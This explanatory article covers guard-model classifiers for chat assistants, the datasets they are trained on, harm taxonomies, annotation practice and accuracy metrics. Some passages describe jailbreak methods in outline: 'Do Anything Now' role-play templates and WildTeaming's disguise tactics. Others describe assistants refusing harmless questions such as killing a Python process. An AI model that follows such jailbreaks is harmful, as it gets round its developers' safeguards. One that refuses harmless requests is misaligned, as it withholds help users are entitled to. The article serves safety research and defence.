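# Safety datasets of human–LLM conversations and the lightweight guard models trained on them

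## What is a guard model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A guard model is a classifier that checks the messages users send to a language model, or the model's replies, for harmful content and usually labels them "safe" or "unsafe". Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and are trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies use guard models to block harmful requests to their assistants, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers use them to score how safely an assistant behaves. Most recent guard models are themselves language models that developers have trained further on thousands of conversations with safety labels.

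### One exchange, two checks

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to shoplift unnoticed, and the developer has placed one guard on the prompt (the user's message) and another on the response. The prompt guard checks the message alone, before the assistant receives it. If the guard doesn't flag the message, the assistant writes an answer. The response guard then checks that answer with the prompt as context, because an answer like "yes, that usually works" is hard to judge without the question.

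Some systems run both checks at the end. OpenAI offers developers a setting that returns scores for the input and the output along with the generated answer. The model writes its answer regardless of the scores, so the developer has to check them before showing the answer to anyone. When an answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the last piece, so a developer who wants to block harmful text has to hold back the whole answer until then. A check can also fail and return an error instead of scores, in which case the developer has to decide whether to let the unchecked message through.

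The application around the guard determines what happens to a flagged message. It may drop the message, send it to a human reviewer or act against an account that keeps sending such messages. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, responds more mildly to flags in its model Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small separate classifiers that check for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. When one fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Opus 5 has a similar fallback. If the user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

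### Why developers add a separate classifier

Developers already train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the chip maker Nvidia, points out that this training takes a lot of resources, the resulting models remain vulnerable, and nobody has settled how to make an assistant safe without making it less helpful. A user can often get past the training with a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that the assistant complies. In *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), adding a guard model to a chat interface cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%. This is evidence that a second check can help, but weaker evidence of how much it will help in use, because the researchers were testing their own guard and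 attackers who know a guard can adapt to it.

There is also a commercial reason to use a separate classifier. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI write in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that a provider wants some assurance that its models follow its policies, while a customer may need tighter control, as in an educational product. A separate classifier allows a school's application to be stricter than another customer's, even when both use the same assistant. It also scores every message, and the provider can count and track these scores over time.

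The two safeguards are easy to confuse from the outside. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both return the stop reason "refusal", and that only another field identifies the classifier responsible. Adding a guard model also means running one more model on each message, and it will block some harmless messages by mistake.

### Three decisions about one exchange

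Prompt classification labels the user's message, and response classification labels the assistant's answer given that message. The two labels often differ. OpenAI lists "how to shoplift" as an example of its "illicit" category, so the prompt in the example above is harmful. If the assistant declines and adds that theft can lead to prosecution, the response is safe. A single label for the whole exchange would either count the refusal as a violation or miss the harmful request.

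A safe question can also get an unsafe answer. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

A guard may also classify whether the assistant refused. Harm labels don't capture this. Rao and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. An assistant may explain how to do it, or may mistake the question for one about violence and decline. Both answers are harmless, but only the explanation is useful, so developers have to detect refusals directly to measure how often an assistant refuses without cause.

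Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes the label of an exchange as a triple of zeros and ones: whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant complied, and whether the response is harmful. Na's guard model has a separate output for each. The examples so far look like this:

| Exchange | Request harmful | Assistant complied | Response harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to shoplift; the assistant declines | 1 | 0 | 0 |
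| How to buy a tiger; "steal one" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| How to kill a Python process; the assistant declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to kill a Python process; the assistant explains | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rao and colleagues tested how well a guard without a refusal output can detect refusals. They counted a "harmful" verdict on the response as compliance and a "safe" verdict as refusal. Llama Guard 2, a widely used guard from Meta, scored 64.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure explained below. A search for typical refusal phrases scored 71.0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 with suitable instructions scored 98.1. The test includes many harmless questions that look harmful, and the rule wrongly counts safe answers to them as refusals. On harmful prompts alone, Llama Guard 2 scored 85.0.

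Refusals can also cause errors in response classification. OpenAI warns that a refusal may still trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the verdict on a response to "safe" whenever the guard detects a refusal. The rule removes these false alarms, but it can also hide a harmful answer that the guard mistakes for a refusal.

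### From toxicity scores to language models

Automatic moderation is older than chat assistants. In 2017 Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched Perspective API, a free service that scored text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", meaning roughly that a comment is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and scored each text without the surrounding conversation. Its last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In August 2022 OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint, whose targets include sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). A later version also accepts images and covers more categories (*Upgrading the Moderation API with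 our new multimodal moderation model*). In both services the operator fixes the categories. In December 2023 Inan and colleagues at Meta objected that such services applied one policy to everybody, did not treat the user's and the assistant's messages as separate problems, gave customers no model to adapt, and relied on small models. They proposed Llama Guard, a language model with seven billion weights that takes the list of harm categories as part of its input. Many later guards follow this pattern.

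Developers train both generations of classifier in two stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict missing pieces of text in an enormous unlabelled collection. This sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples for one task, here messages with safety labels. They can adjust every weight or use a method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

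A guard model can be either an encoder, which processes the whole text at once in both directions, or a decoder, which processes it from left to right and can generate text. In "How to kill a Python process?", an encoder's representation of "kill" can draw on "process", but a decoder can combine the two words only once it reaches "process". Encoders suit tasks with a short list of possible answers, and decoders are the usual design for chat assistants. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, pretrained an encoder and a decoder together for the later version of that service. To score comments, they could replace the decoder with a small output layer, which left a model of about 102 million weights.

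The two designs are hard to compare when the models also differ in size or pretraining. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, therefore used the matched Ettin pair, an encoder and a decoder with 400 million weights each. Both have 28 layers and were trained on the same two trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The encoder learned to fill in hidden tokens, and the decoder learned to predict the next one. Any difference in their results after the same fine-tuning can come only from the direction of reading and the pretraining task that goes with it.

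### Measuring accuracy

For example, a guard might be tested on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 80 of the harmful messages and misses 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so it raises 125 flags in all.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful messages that the guard flags | 80/100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless messages that the guard flags | 45/900 = 5% |
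| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 80/125 = 64% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the recall on harmful and on harmless messages | (80% + 95%)/2 = 87.5% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, 36% of the flagged messages are harmless, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones nine to one here. Precision falls further as harmful messages become rarer, even if the guard stays the same. In real traffic they can be very rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled.

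F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If the guard flagged all 1,000 messages, its recall would be 100% and its precision 10%. The ordinary mean of these is 55%, but F1 is about 0.18. F1 does not count the 855 harmless messages that the guard in the example rightly leaves alone, and its value depends on which class is the target. For the harmless class, the same guard has an F1 of about 0.96. Na reports F1 for the harmful class, or for refusals where those are the target. Zaratiana and colleagues report macro-averaged F1, which usually means the average over the classes. For this guard, that average would be 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the harmful class alone. F1 figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version of the measure.

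Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% in the example, but a guard that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. Alderete and colleagues give the real example of ToxicChat, a collection of 10,165 prompts from chatbot users, of which 7.3% are toxic. Always answering "safe" would give 92.7% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, because recall would be 100% on safe prompts and 0% on toxic ones. They use balanced accuracy as their main measure for this reason, and because it does not depend on how common harmful messages are in the test set. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited the work of human labellers. Agreement with the auditors could be very high simply because almost everything was harmless, so the team computed F1 on a sample with a high share of suspect items.

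All these figures require a yes-or-no answer from the guard. Many guards first produce a score, for example between 0 and 1, and flag a message when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. Alderete and colleagues define it equivalently, and more intuitively, as the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. If two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so ROC-AUC is about 0.83. Scores that carry no information give a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

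A guard can rank messages well and still have a bad threshold. If every harmful message scored 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1, ROC-AUC would be a perfect 1.0, but a guard with its threshold at 0.5 would catch none of the harmful messages. Na therefore also measures recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which is closer to the choice an operator faces.

In these formulas, "harmful" means that somebody labelled the message harmful. Hartmann and colleagues stress that such a test measures agreement with the labels, whatever concept lies behind them. They cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's toxicity scores were compared with human judgements of political incivility and did not exceed an F1 of 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective detected incivility poorly, but this result does not show how well it detects toxicity as Jigsaw defined it.

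## Where do the training conversations come from?

To train a guard model, developers need thousands of labelled prompts and, if the model will also classify responses, answers to those prompts. They take prompts from logs of real chatbot use, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful responses, and jailbreaks that users share online. They also have language models write prompts. Each source covers some kinds of request better than others. Language models write the answers too, and the choice of model affects both what a guard can learn and who may legally use the data.

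### Logged traffic

Logs record how people talk to chatbots when nobody has asked them to test one. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled messages that users sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. It kept only the first message of each conversation and Vicuna's answer, and discarded uninformative text and the few non-English messages. Of the remaining 10,166 prompts, 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. Alderete and colleagues give a toxicity rate of 7.3%, which comes from a later release with one fewer prompt.

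Older toxicity data came mostly from social media, where people post opinions, whereas people ask chatbots questions or give them instructions. To see how much this difference matters, Lin and colleagues trained the same encoder on different datasets and tested it on ToxicChat. Training on half of ToxicChat gave an F1 of 72.1. The best of six older datasets gave 51.6, and a mixture of all six gave 42.7. The difference in wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two halves of ToxicChat also share one definition of toxicity.

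Serious harm is rare in logs. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about four on self-harm and one or two hateful threats, far too few to learn from.

A company with very large logs can search them for training examples. Markov and colleagues scored a large random sample of production data with their current moderation model, then chose some messages for labelling at random, some because they scored high for a category, and some because they scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. This method, called active learning, captured up to 22 times as many undesired examples of rare kinds. However, harmful messages to which the current model confidently gives a low score can enter the dataset only through the random portion.

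Few people outside the companies that run chatbots have logs of user conversations. Markov and colleagues assembled OpenAI's public moderation set from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, and from model-generated text, so it contains no chats. Lin and colleagues took their conversations from the Vicuna demo, and they acknowledge that its visitors may differ from the users of ChatGPT and other large services. Their sample also covers only two weeks, so it misses later jailbreaks and uses of chatbots.

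### Red-team dialogues

In 2022 Anthropic published hh-rlhf, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and a separate set of red-team dialogues, in which people try to make a system produce something harmful. Both became common sources for safety datasets. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from more than 28,000 red-team prompts, taken from Anthropic's dialogues and one other source. It used only the opening question of each dialogue, which excludes attempts that build up over several turns. The prompts average fewer than 14 words.

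This source supplies many harmful examples. Annotators labelled 55% of the question–answer pairs in BeaverTails unsafe, while only 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat were toxic. The proportion of harmful content in data like BeaverTails is much higher than a guard will receive in use, and the harmless examples may be too few or too similar to teach it what ordinary requests look like.

Red-teaming doesn't cover all harms evenly either. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 26,541 examples built on hh-rlhf prompts, now usually called Aegis 1.0. The paper lists 2,979 examples of criminal planning but only 190 of suicide and self-harm and 66 of sexual content involving minors. The wording may be unrepresentative too, because a red-teamer posing as a person in crisis won't necessarily write like one.

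### Collected jailbreaks

Users share jailbreaks on forums, often as templates into which anyone can insert a request. One famous family, "Do Anything Now", tells the chatbot to play a character without rules. A research collection of forum posts has the same name. The version that Alderete and colleagues used has 15,140 posts from before the end of 2023, of which 1,405 are jailbreak templates and the rest are ordinary prompts.

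These posts have a median length of 209 tokens, compared with 14 for the chat messages in ToxicChat, and 44% of them exceed 256 tokens. A guard that reads only the first 256 tokens would miss the end of those longer posts, which may contain the actual request.

The labels in forum collections record whether somebody shared a post as a jailbreak, and a template that only describes a character may contain no harmful request. If a developer treats every template as unsafe, the guard learns to flag role-play instructions even when they contain no harmful request. An operator may want this, but it is a different task from recognising harm. Forum collections also over-represent jailbreaks that circulated widely. Developers have had time to train their assistants against these, and attackers may keep newer ones to themselves.

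### Model-written prompts

A language model can write examples that other sources lack. Markov and colleagues had too little text on self-harm to train a first classifier, so they used GPT-3 to generate some. They varied the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and the writing level in their instructions to keep the results from being too similar.

They also used artificial text to correct a specific error. An early classifier marked the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team filled sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object, for example "black blanket", and labelled only the sentences about people hateful. Adding 69,000 such examples raised average precision on hateful content (measured across all thresholds) from 0.417 to 0.551. Performance fell when the team added less carefully made text from GPT-3,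 which was twice the size of their existing training set and labelled by what they had asked the model to write.

WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard model, makes the most elaborate use of model-written prompts. Rao and colleagues first generated plain harmful requests across 13 risk categories. GPT-4 then wrote harmless counterparts, including some that superficially resemble harmful prompts and others that discuss sensitive subjects safely.

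Rao and colleagues used a method called WildTeaming to turn plain requests into jailbreaks. It starts with two public collections of logged chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. OpenAI's moderation service picks out potentially harmful messages, and GPT-4 separates each user's intent from the tactics used to disguise it. The method then rewrites a plain request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The team also applied it to harmless requests. The prompts without a response include 11,289 harmful jailbreaks and 11,411 harmless requests disguised in the same way, so a guard model can't identify harmful prompts by detecting the disguise alone.

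The combinations of these real tactics are artificial, and the pool excludes any tactics that the moderation service misses. The same research programme produced WildJailbreak, a fully synthetic collection with 261,538 training prompts. OR-Bench, published in 2025, contains 655 toxic prompts and 80,359 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Language models wrote and filtered them, and researchers use them mainly to test for false alarms.

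### The main datasets compared

The table lists the datasets by year of publication. CC BY allows any use with credit to the source, CC BY-NC excludes commercial use, and MIT is a permissive software licence.

| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Licence or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set (2022) | 1,680 texts, for testing | Web pages and model-written text | None | MIT |
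| ToxicChat (2023) | 10,166 prompts | Logged traffic | Vicuna | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 99,734 different pairs from 16,851 prompts | Red-team dialogues | Alpaca-7B | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Aegis 1.0 (2024) | 26,541 examples | hh-rlhf | Mistral | Public release announced with the paper |
| WildGuardMix (2024) | 86,759 training and 5,299 test items | Mostly model-written | Eight models, and GPT-4 for difficult cases | Use of GPT-4 limits commercial training |
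| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | 34,248 samples | hh-rlhf, Do-Anything-Now, AART, Do-Not-Answer | Mistral-7B-v0.1; Gemma-2-27B for refusals | CC BY 4.0 |

The size and licence of the OpenAI set are those of a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmathys's *openai-moderation-api-evaluation*.

The sizes in the table are counts of different things. Ji and colleagues advertise 333,963 question–answer pairs for BeaverTails, but only 99,734 are distinct. Each received 3.34 annotations on average, so the larger figure is in effect a count of annotations. More than half of the training items in WildGuardMix are prompts without a response, so they can't be used for response classification.

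By Rao and colleagues' counts, about 87% of the WildGuardMix training items are synthetic, 11% come from older datasets of human-written prompts, and 2% are logged traffic. In their Aegis 2.0 paper, Ghosh and colleagues say 85% of the dataset was generated with GPT-4. This is a loose description, because a group of eight models that included GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama 3 wrote most of the answers. GPT-4 helped with the prompts, wrote some difficult answers and checked the labels of others.

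### What is in Aegis 2.0

Aegis 2.0 contains 16,880 standalone prompts and 17,368 prompt–response pairs. Its prompts come from hh-rlhf, the Do-Anything-Now collection, AART (AI-assisted red-teaming), and Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible assistant should decline. Ghosh and colleagues describe the potentially harmful prompts as taken from real-world interactions rather than synthetic. This is only partly accurate. Much of the collection is human writing, but the AART prompts are machine-assisted and many of the others come from people who were testing a model, so the collection is not a sample of ordinary use.

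Human annotators labelled 29,048 samples in Aegis 2.0. The majority label was unsafe for 52% of them, safe for 35% and "Needs Caution", which is for ambiguous cases, for 13%. The team says that both threats and sexual content involving minors are still underrepresented and that the text is mainly English. An automatic topic analysis found that Aegis 2.0 has more on racism, immigration, politics and relationships than WildGuardMix, which has more on the environment, banking and particular companies. Cybersecurity, hate speech, health and violent crime are well represented in both.

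Aegis 2.0 extends Aegis 1.0, and both papers report the same total of 86,736 human annotations. This suggests that the two datasets share much of their labelled material, so a developer shouldn't count them as independent sources.

Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model from 2023 with seven billion weights, wrote the responses for 12,168 of the pairs. It suited the project because its licence allows commercial use and it had little safety training. Ghosh and colleagues inspected its answers and found that it complied with many harmful requests, which newer assistants tend to refuse. A response classifier needs harmful answers like these as examples of what to flag. The dataset then had too few refusals, so the team used Google's Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 more.

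The team lists the reliance on Mistral as a limitation. A guard trained on these pairs learns from harmful answers in only one model's style. One published answer, to a question about sending a bomb by post, opens by asking whether the user is joking and continues with rambling text about parcels and false identity cards. The team did not check the answers for coherence. A stronger, jailbroken model would probably write a more fluent and useful answer, and a guard may not recognise the same harm in a different style.

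All 5,200 of Gemma's refusals are labeled safe, while the unsafe answers come from Mistral, so a guard could lower its training error by learning to tell the two models apart. Nobody has shown that guards trained on Aegis 2.0 do this, but Markov and colleagues observed a similar shortcut in their own classifier. When its training data were unbalanced, it could learn to treat anything of the form "X is hateful" as hateful. Including both safe and unsafe answers from each of several models would reduce the risk. BeaverTails and ToxicChat each rely on one response model, and WildGuardMix uses the widest range of models in the table.

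### Licences and terms of use

Ghosh and colleagues avoided using a leading commercial model, which could have given them better-written answers, because of the terms attached to such models' output. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. A company that trains a product on text from GPT-4 may therefore run a legal risk even if the dataset's publisher grants a permissive licence.

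The restriction can also pass through another model. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned their chatbot on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a site called ShareGPT, and Vicuna then generated the answers in ToxicChat. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the licensing of ShareGPT data limits commercial use of ToxicChat. They object to BeaverTails on similar grounds, because its response model, Alpaca-7B, was trained on text generated by OpenAI models. They took the cautious view on the legal question of whether a contract between OpenAI and its customer binds someone who later downloads the text.

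This argument applies mainly to response classification. People wrote the prompts in ToxicChat, so a developer who needs only a prompt guard could ignore Vicuna's answers. But the dataset's own non-commercial licence still rules out using it in a product.

Aegis 2.0 uses prompt collections whose licences a legal department had approved, and response models that permit commercial use. Openly licensed models also helped label the responses, although WildGuard could have been used ready-made. In January 2025, the paper described the result as the first training dataset for content moderation that is fully suitable for commercial use. The licensing requirements left the dataset dependent on an older response model.

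The permissive licence also makes it easier to build on the data. In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues prepared for release a companion set of 29,095 one-sentence explanations of the prompt labels, written by Ministral 3 8B, a newer model from Mistral's developer. The set adds a new kind of training text to Aegis 2.0 but no new conversations.

### Consent and privacy

Logged chats also raise a question of consent, because the people who wrote them were using a service, not contributing to a dataset. Visitors to the Vicuna demo saw a notice that the service collects dialogue data and may distribute it under a CC BY licence. Lin and colleagues regard this as consent and also obtained permission from the Vicuna team. This consent is weak, because even visitors who read the notice couldn't know that researchers would label their messages for toxicity and publish them.

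The demo did not identify its users, but people can reveal names and other personal details in what they type. Lin and colleagues removed the details they could find by hand and labelled the messages themselves instead of sending them to crowdworkers. They did send messages to OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, a step they considered harmless. They also planned an access form for people who want the data. The form also addresses the risk that attackers could search the dataset for prompts that get past a guard trained on it.

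OpenAI masks personal information in the production data it uses for training and keeps that data private. This protects users better than publication, but outside researchers cannot check the masking or reuse the examples. Model-written prompts largely avoid this privacy problem, but datasets that include them can still draw on real users. WildGuardMix contains 1,888 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and its artificial jailbreaks use tactics that real users devised in those chats, so any flaw in the original consent also affects the new dataset.

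### Errors in the released Aegis 2.0 files

Before training their own models, Alderete and colleagues audited the public files of Aegis 2.0. They found 33,416 rows, 832 fewer than the paper reports. In 990 of these rows, the prompt is just the word "REDACTED" and a pointer to a collection that the release doesn't include. A developer who overlooks this would train the guard on 911 copies of a placeholder.

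The training data also contain many repetitions. The refusals are in a second file of 5,000 rows, which repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts from the main file with new answers. This helps with response classification, but it means a prompt guard is trained on the same unsafe prompts repeatedly. Adding the file raises the share of unsafe training prompts from 50.7% to 59.1%, and Alderete and colleagues suspect that this makes their models flag more harmless prompts. After they removed unusable rows, 29,095 remained, with only 23,076 different prompts, 165 of which occur with both labels.

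The most serious error is that 219 of the 1,964 test rows share a prompt with the training data, and in 34 of those the two labels differ. Ghosh and colleagues drew the test set by stratified sampling, which keeps the mix of examples similar in the training and test sets but can split rows with the same prompt between them. The labels may conflict because annotators judged whole conversations and each prompt took the label of its conversation, so the same prompt could receive different labels when it appeared with different answers.

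Overlap of this kind usually makes scores too high, because a model can repeat a label it has memorised. Here some of the labels conflict, which shrinks this effect and can lower scores instead. Suppose a guard is right on 80% of new prompts and always repeats the training label for a prompt it has seen. It would get 185 of the 219 shared rows right, or 84%, and its accuracy on all 1,928 usable test rows would be 80.5%, half a point too high. If all the labels agreed, its accuracy would be 82.3%. A guard that is right on 90% of new prompts would fall to 89.4%, because the conflicting labels it repeated would be marked wrong.

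These distortions are small, but so are many of the reported differences between guard models. They also affect only guards trained on Aegis 2.0, which makes comparisons with other guards less fair. Alderete and colleagues removed the shared prompts from the test set, leaving 1,709 rows. They reported the problem to the dataset's maintainers on 27 September 2026, and it was still open when they published.

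Two datasets can share prompts even after duplicates are removed within each one, so a test on one isn't necessarily independent of training on the other. Prompts from hh-rlhf appear in Aegis 1.0, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and Rao and colleagues also included prompts from the Aegis 1.0 training set in WildGuardMix. Ghosh and colleagues tested WildGuard on Aegis 2.0 and treated the test as out of distribution, meaning that the text came from a different collection than the training data. WildGuard scored higher than the other outside models, with an F1 of 0.82 on prompts, but it may have been trained on some of those prompts.

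## How are harm categories defined and applied by human annotators?

Annotators need a written policy that defines what counts as harmful before they can label a conversation. Inan and colleagues divide such a policy into a harm taxonomy, which lists the categories, and guidelines, which define what content is permitted and forbidden within each category. Two policies can use the same category name but forbid different content.

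### Four harm taxonomies

Llama Guard has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The last covers only crimes that fit none of the other five. The list has no category for privacy, defamation or false information. Inan and colleagues call it a sample taxonomy and don't claim it covers every risk.

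BeaverTails has fourteen harm categories. Six resemble Llama Guard's: hate speech, violence, drugs and weapons, self-harm, sexual content, and theft and financial crime. Five more cover discrimination, privacy violations, terrorism and organised crime, child abuse, and animal abuse. The other three are much broader: non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or spreading rumours), controversial topics and politics, and misinformation about ethics, law and safety.

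*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of twelve hazards published by MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", and a provider can switch them off where they don't matter. The list is only for judging responses. For most crimes, a response may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

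Aegis 2.0 draws on an earlier version of the MLCommons list and on the categories of OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard. Its twelve core categories separate violence from hate, and sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, because customers may want to treat them differently. The other eight are suicide and self-harm, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning and confessions, privacy, harassment, threats, and profanity. It also has nine finer categories.

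The differences are largest outside serious crime:

| Content | Llama Guard | BeaverTails | AILuminate | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at nobody in particular | No category | Hate speech, offensive language | No category | Profanity |
| One-sided political opinion | No category | Controversial topics, politics | No category | Possibly political content, misinformation, conspiracy |
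| Medical advice without a disclaimer | No category | Misinformation, if it is false | Specialised advice | Unauthorised advice |
| Copyright infringement | No category of its own | Financial and property crime | Intellectual property | Copyright, trademark, plagiarism |

### The same answer under different policies

The instructions for BeaverTails annotators include an example in which the assistant is asked what it thinks of Trump supporters and answers, "Most of them are people with a low level of education". Ji and colleagues tell annotators to mark this answer unsafe because it is strongly biased and potentially discriminatory.

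An answer that demeans people for their political affiliation is acceptable under AILuminate's definition of hate, which covers only attacks on sensitive personal characteristics. Llama Guard's examples of such characteristics include race, religion and disability but not politics, so the answer is probably safe there too. Aegis 2.0 is harder to apply because its hate category doesn't mention politics, but its harassment category includes political affiliation among the protected characteristics. An annotator could reasonably label the answer as harassment or decide that a general remark about voters harasses nobody.

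AILuminate is sometimes at least as strict as BeaverTails, and Llama Guard can be stricter than AILuminate. Suppose a user writes that they want to hurt themselves, and the assistant's reply is entirely supportive but doesn't mention a helpline or other health resource. The reply violates Llama Guard's guidelines, but it passes under AILuminate because it doesn't enable, encourage or endorse self-harm.

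Policies also differ in what the annotator judges. BeaverTails annotators judge the question and answer together, so a harmful question paired with an answer that removes the risk is labeled safe. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for applying new safety policies without retraining, examines why BeaverTails labels flip under another policy. A major cause is the difference between judging the pair and judging only the prompt. Labels also flip because some categories, such as politics, are broad, and because the original annotators disagreed on some items.

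A small slip in the guidelines can reverse a rule. Aegis 2.0 permits discussion of the arguments for and against gun ownership, but the policy in the Aegis 1.0 paper lists the same line under "Should not". This is probably an editing error, since the "Can" heading is missing from that category, but the text comes from the instructions that Ghosh and colleagues used to train their guards.

### Nine categories from free text

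The nine finer categories in Aegis 2.0 came out of the annotation. When a text seemed unsafe but fitted none of the core categories, annotators chose "Other". They then picked a further harm from a list of suggestions or described it in their own words and explained their choice. Ghosh and colleagues later standardised these answers into nine categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
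- unauthorised advice
- political content, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

This method meant the team didn't have to predict every kind of harm in advance. But the annotators could only report harms they recognised, and the suggestions may have steered them. The grouping was also partly a matter of judgement. The Aegis 1.0 paper also has nine additional categories, but it includes economic harm instead of manipulation. There was little evidence for each category at that stage, since the paper reports only 132 examples of "Other", or about 15 per category.

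### How the annotators worked

Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled the Aegis conversations. Four had a background in engineering and eight in creative writing. They volunteered for the project, signed a notice about its adult content and worked without seeing one another's labels. Their instructions told them to consider the context rather than single words and to choose the smallest set of categories that fitted. If they were unsure whether a text was toxic, they chose "Needs Caution".

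Each conversation received at least three annotations, and a majority vote decided its overall label. The prompt took the same label. If the conversation was unsafe, a jury of LLMs voted on a separate label for the response.

The team divided the data into 11 chunks of 1,000 to 3,000 samples and audited 10–15% of each. The project leads sent corrections back with explanations and held training sessions about every two weeks. Between batches, annotators had at least one full working day to review their own labels.

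Both Aegis papers report about 74% agreement between annotators and a total of 86,736 annotations. That total is slightly too low for Aegis 2.0, because three annotations for each of its 29,048 human-labelled samples would make 87,144. The Aegis 2.0 paper probably repeats both figures from the first paper, which describes a three-month project rather than Aegis 2.0's six-month one, so the 74% may not apply to the whole of Aegis 2.0.

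Ji and colleagues had difficulty reaching agreement with the annotators, about 70 people hired through a contractor, and rejected every batch during the first two weeks. Annotators and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer is also harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers then split the task so that annotators first checked each answer against the fourteen categories separately, then ranked the answers to a prompt. This raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

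Much of the early disagreement was therefore about what the instructions meant. The improvement doesn't prove that the later labels were more correct, because the researchers measured how well annotators reproduced their own judgements.

### What does 74% agreement mean?

The percentage depends on what counts as agreement. Two annotators who choose "threat" and "violence" agree that a text is unsafe but disagree about the category. If the 74% is the share of annotator pairs that agree on whether a text is safe or unsafe, and each text has three annotators, then about 61% of texts received unanimous votes and about 39% received 2–1 votes. This is because all three pairs agree in a unanimous vote, but only one of the three agrees in a 2–1 vote.

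Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. Suppose two annotators each independently flag a random 7% of messages, roughly the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat. They would both flag about 0.5% of the messages and both pass about 86.5%, so they would agree on 87%. This is higher than the 81.68% that Ji and colleagues report for the safe/unsafe label in BeaverTails, even though the random labels carry no information.

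Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

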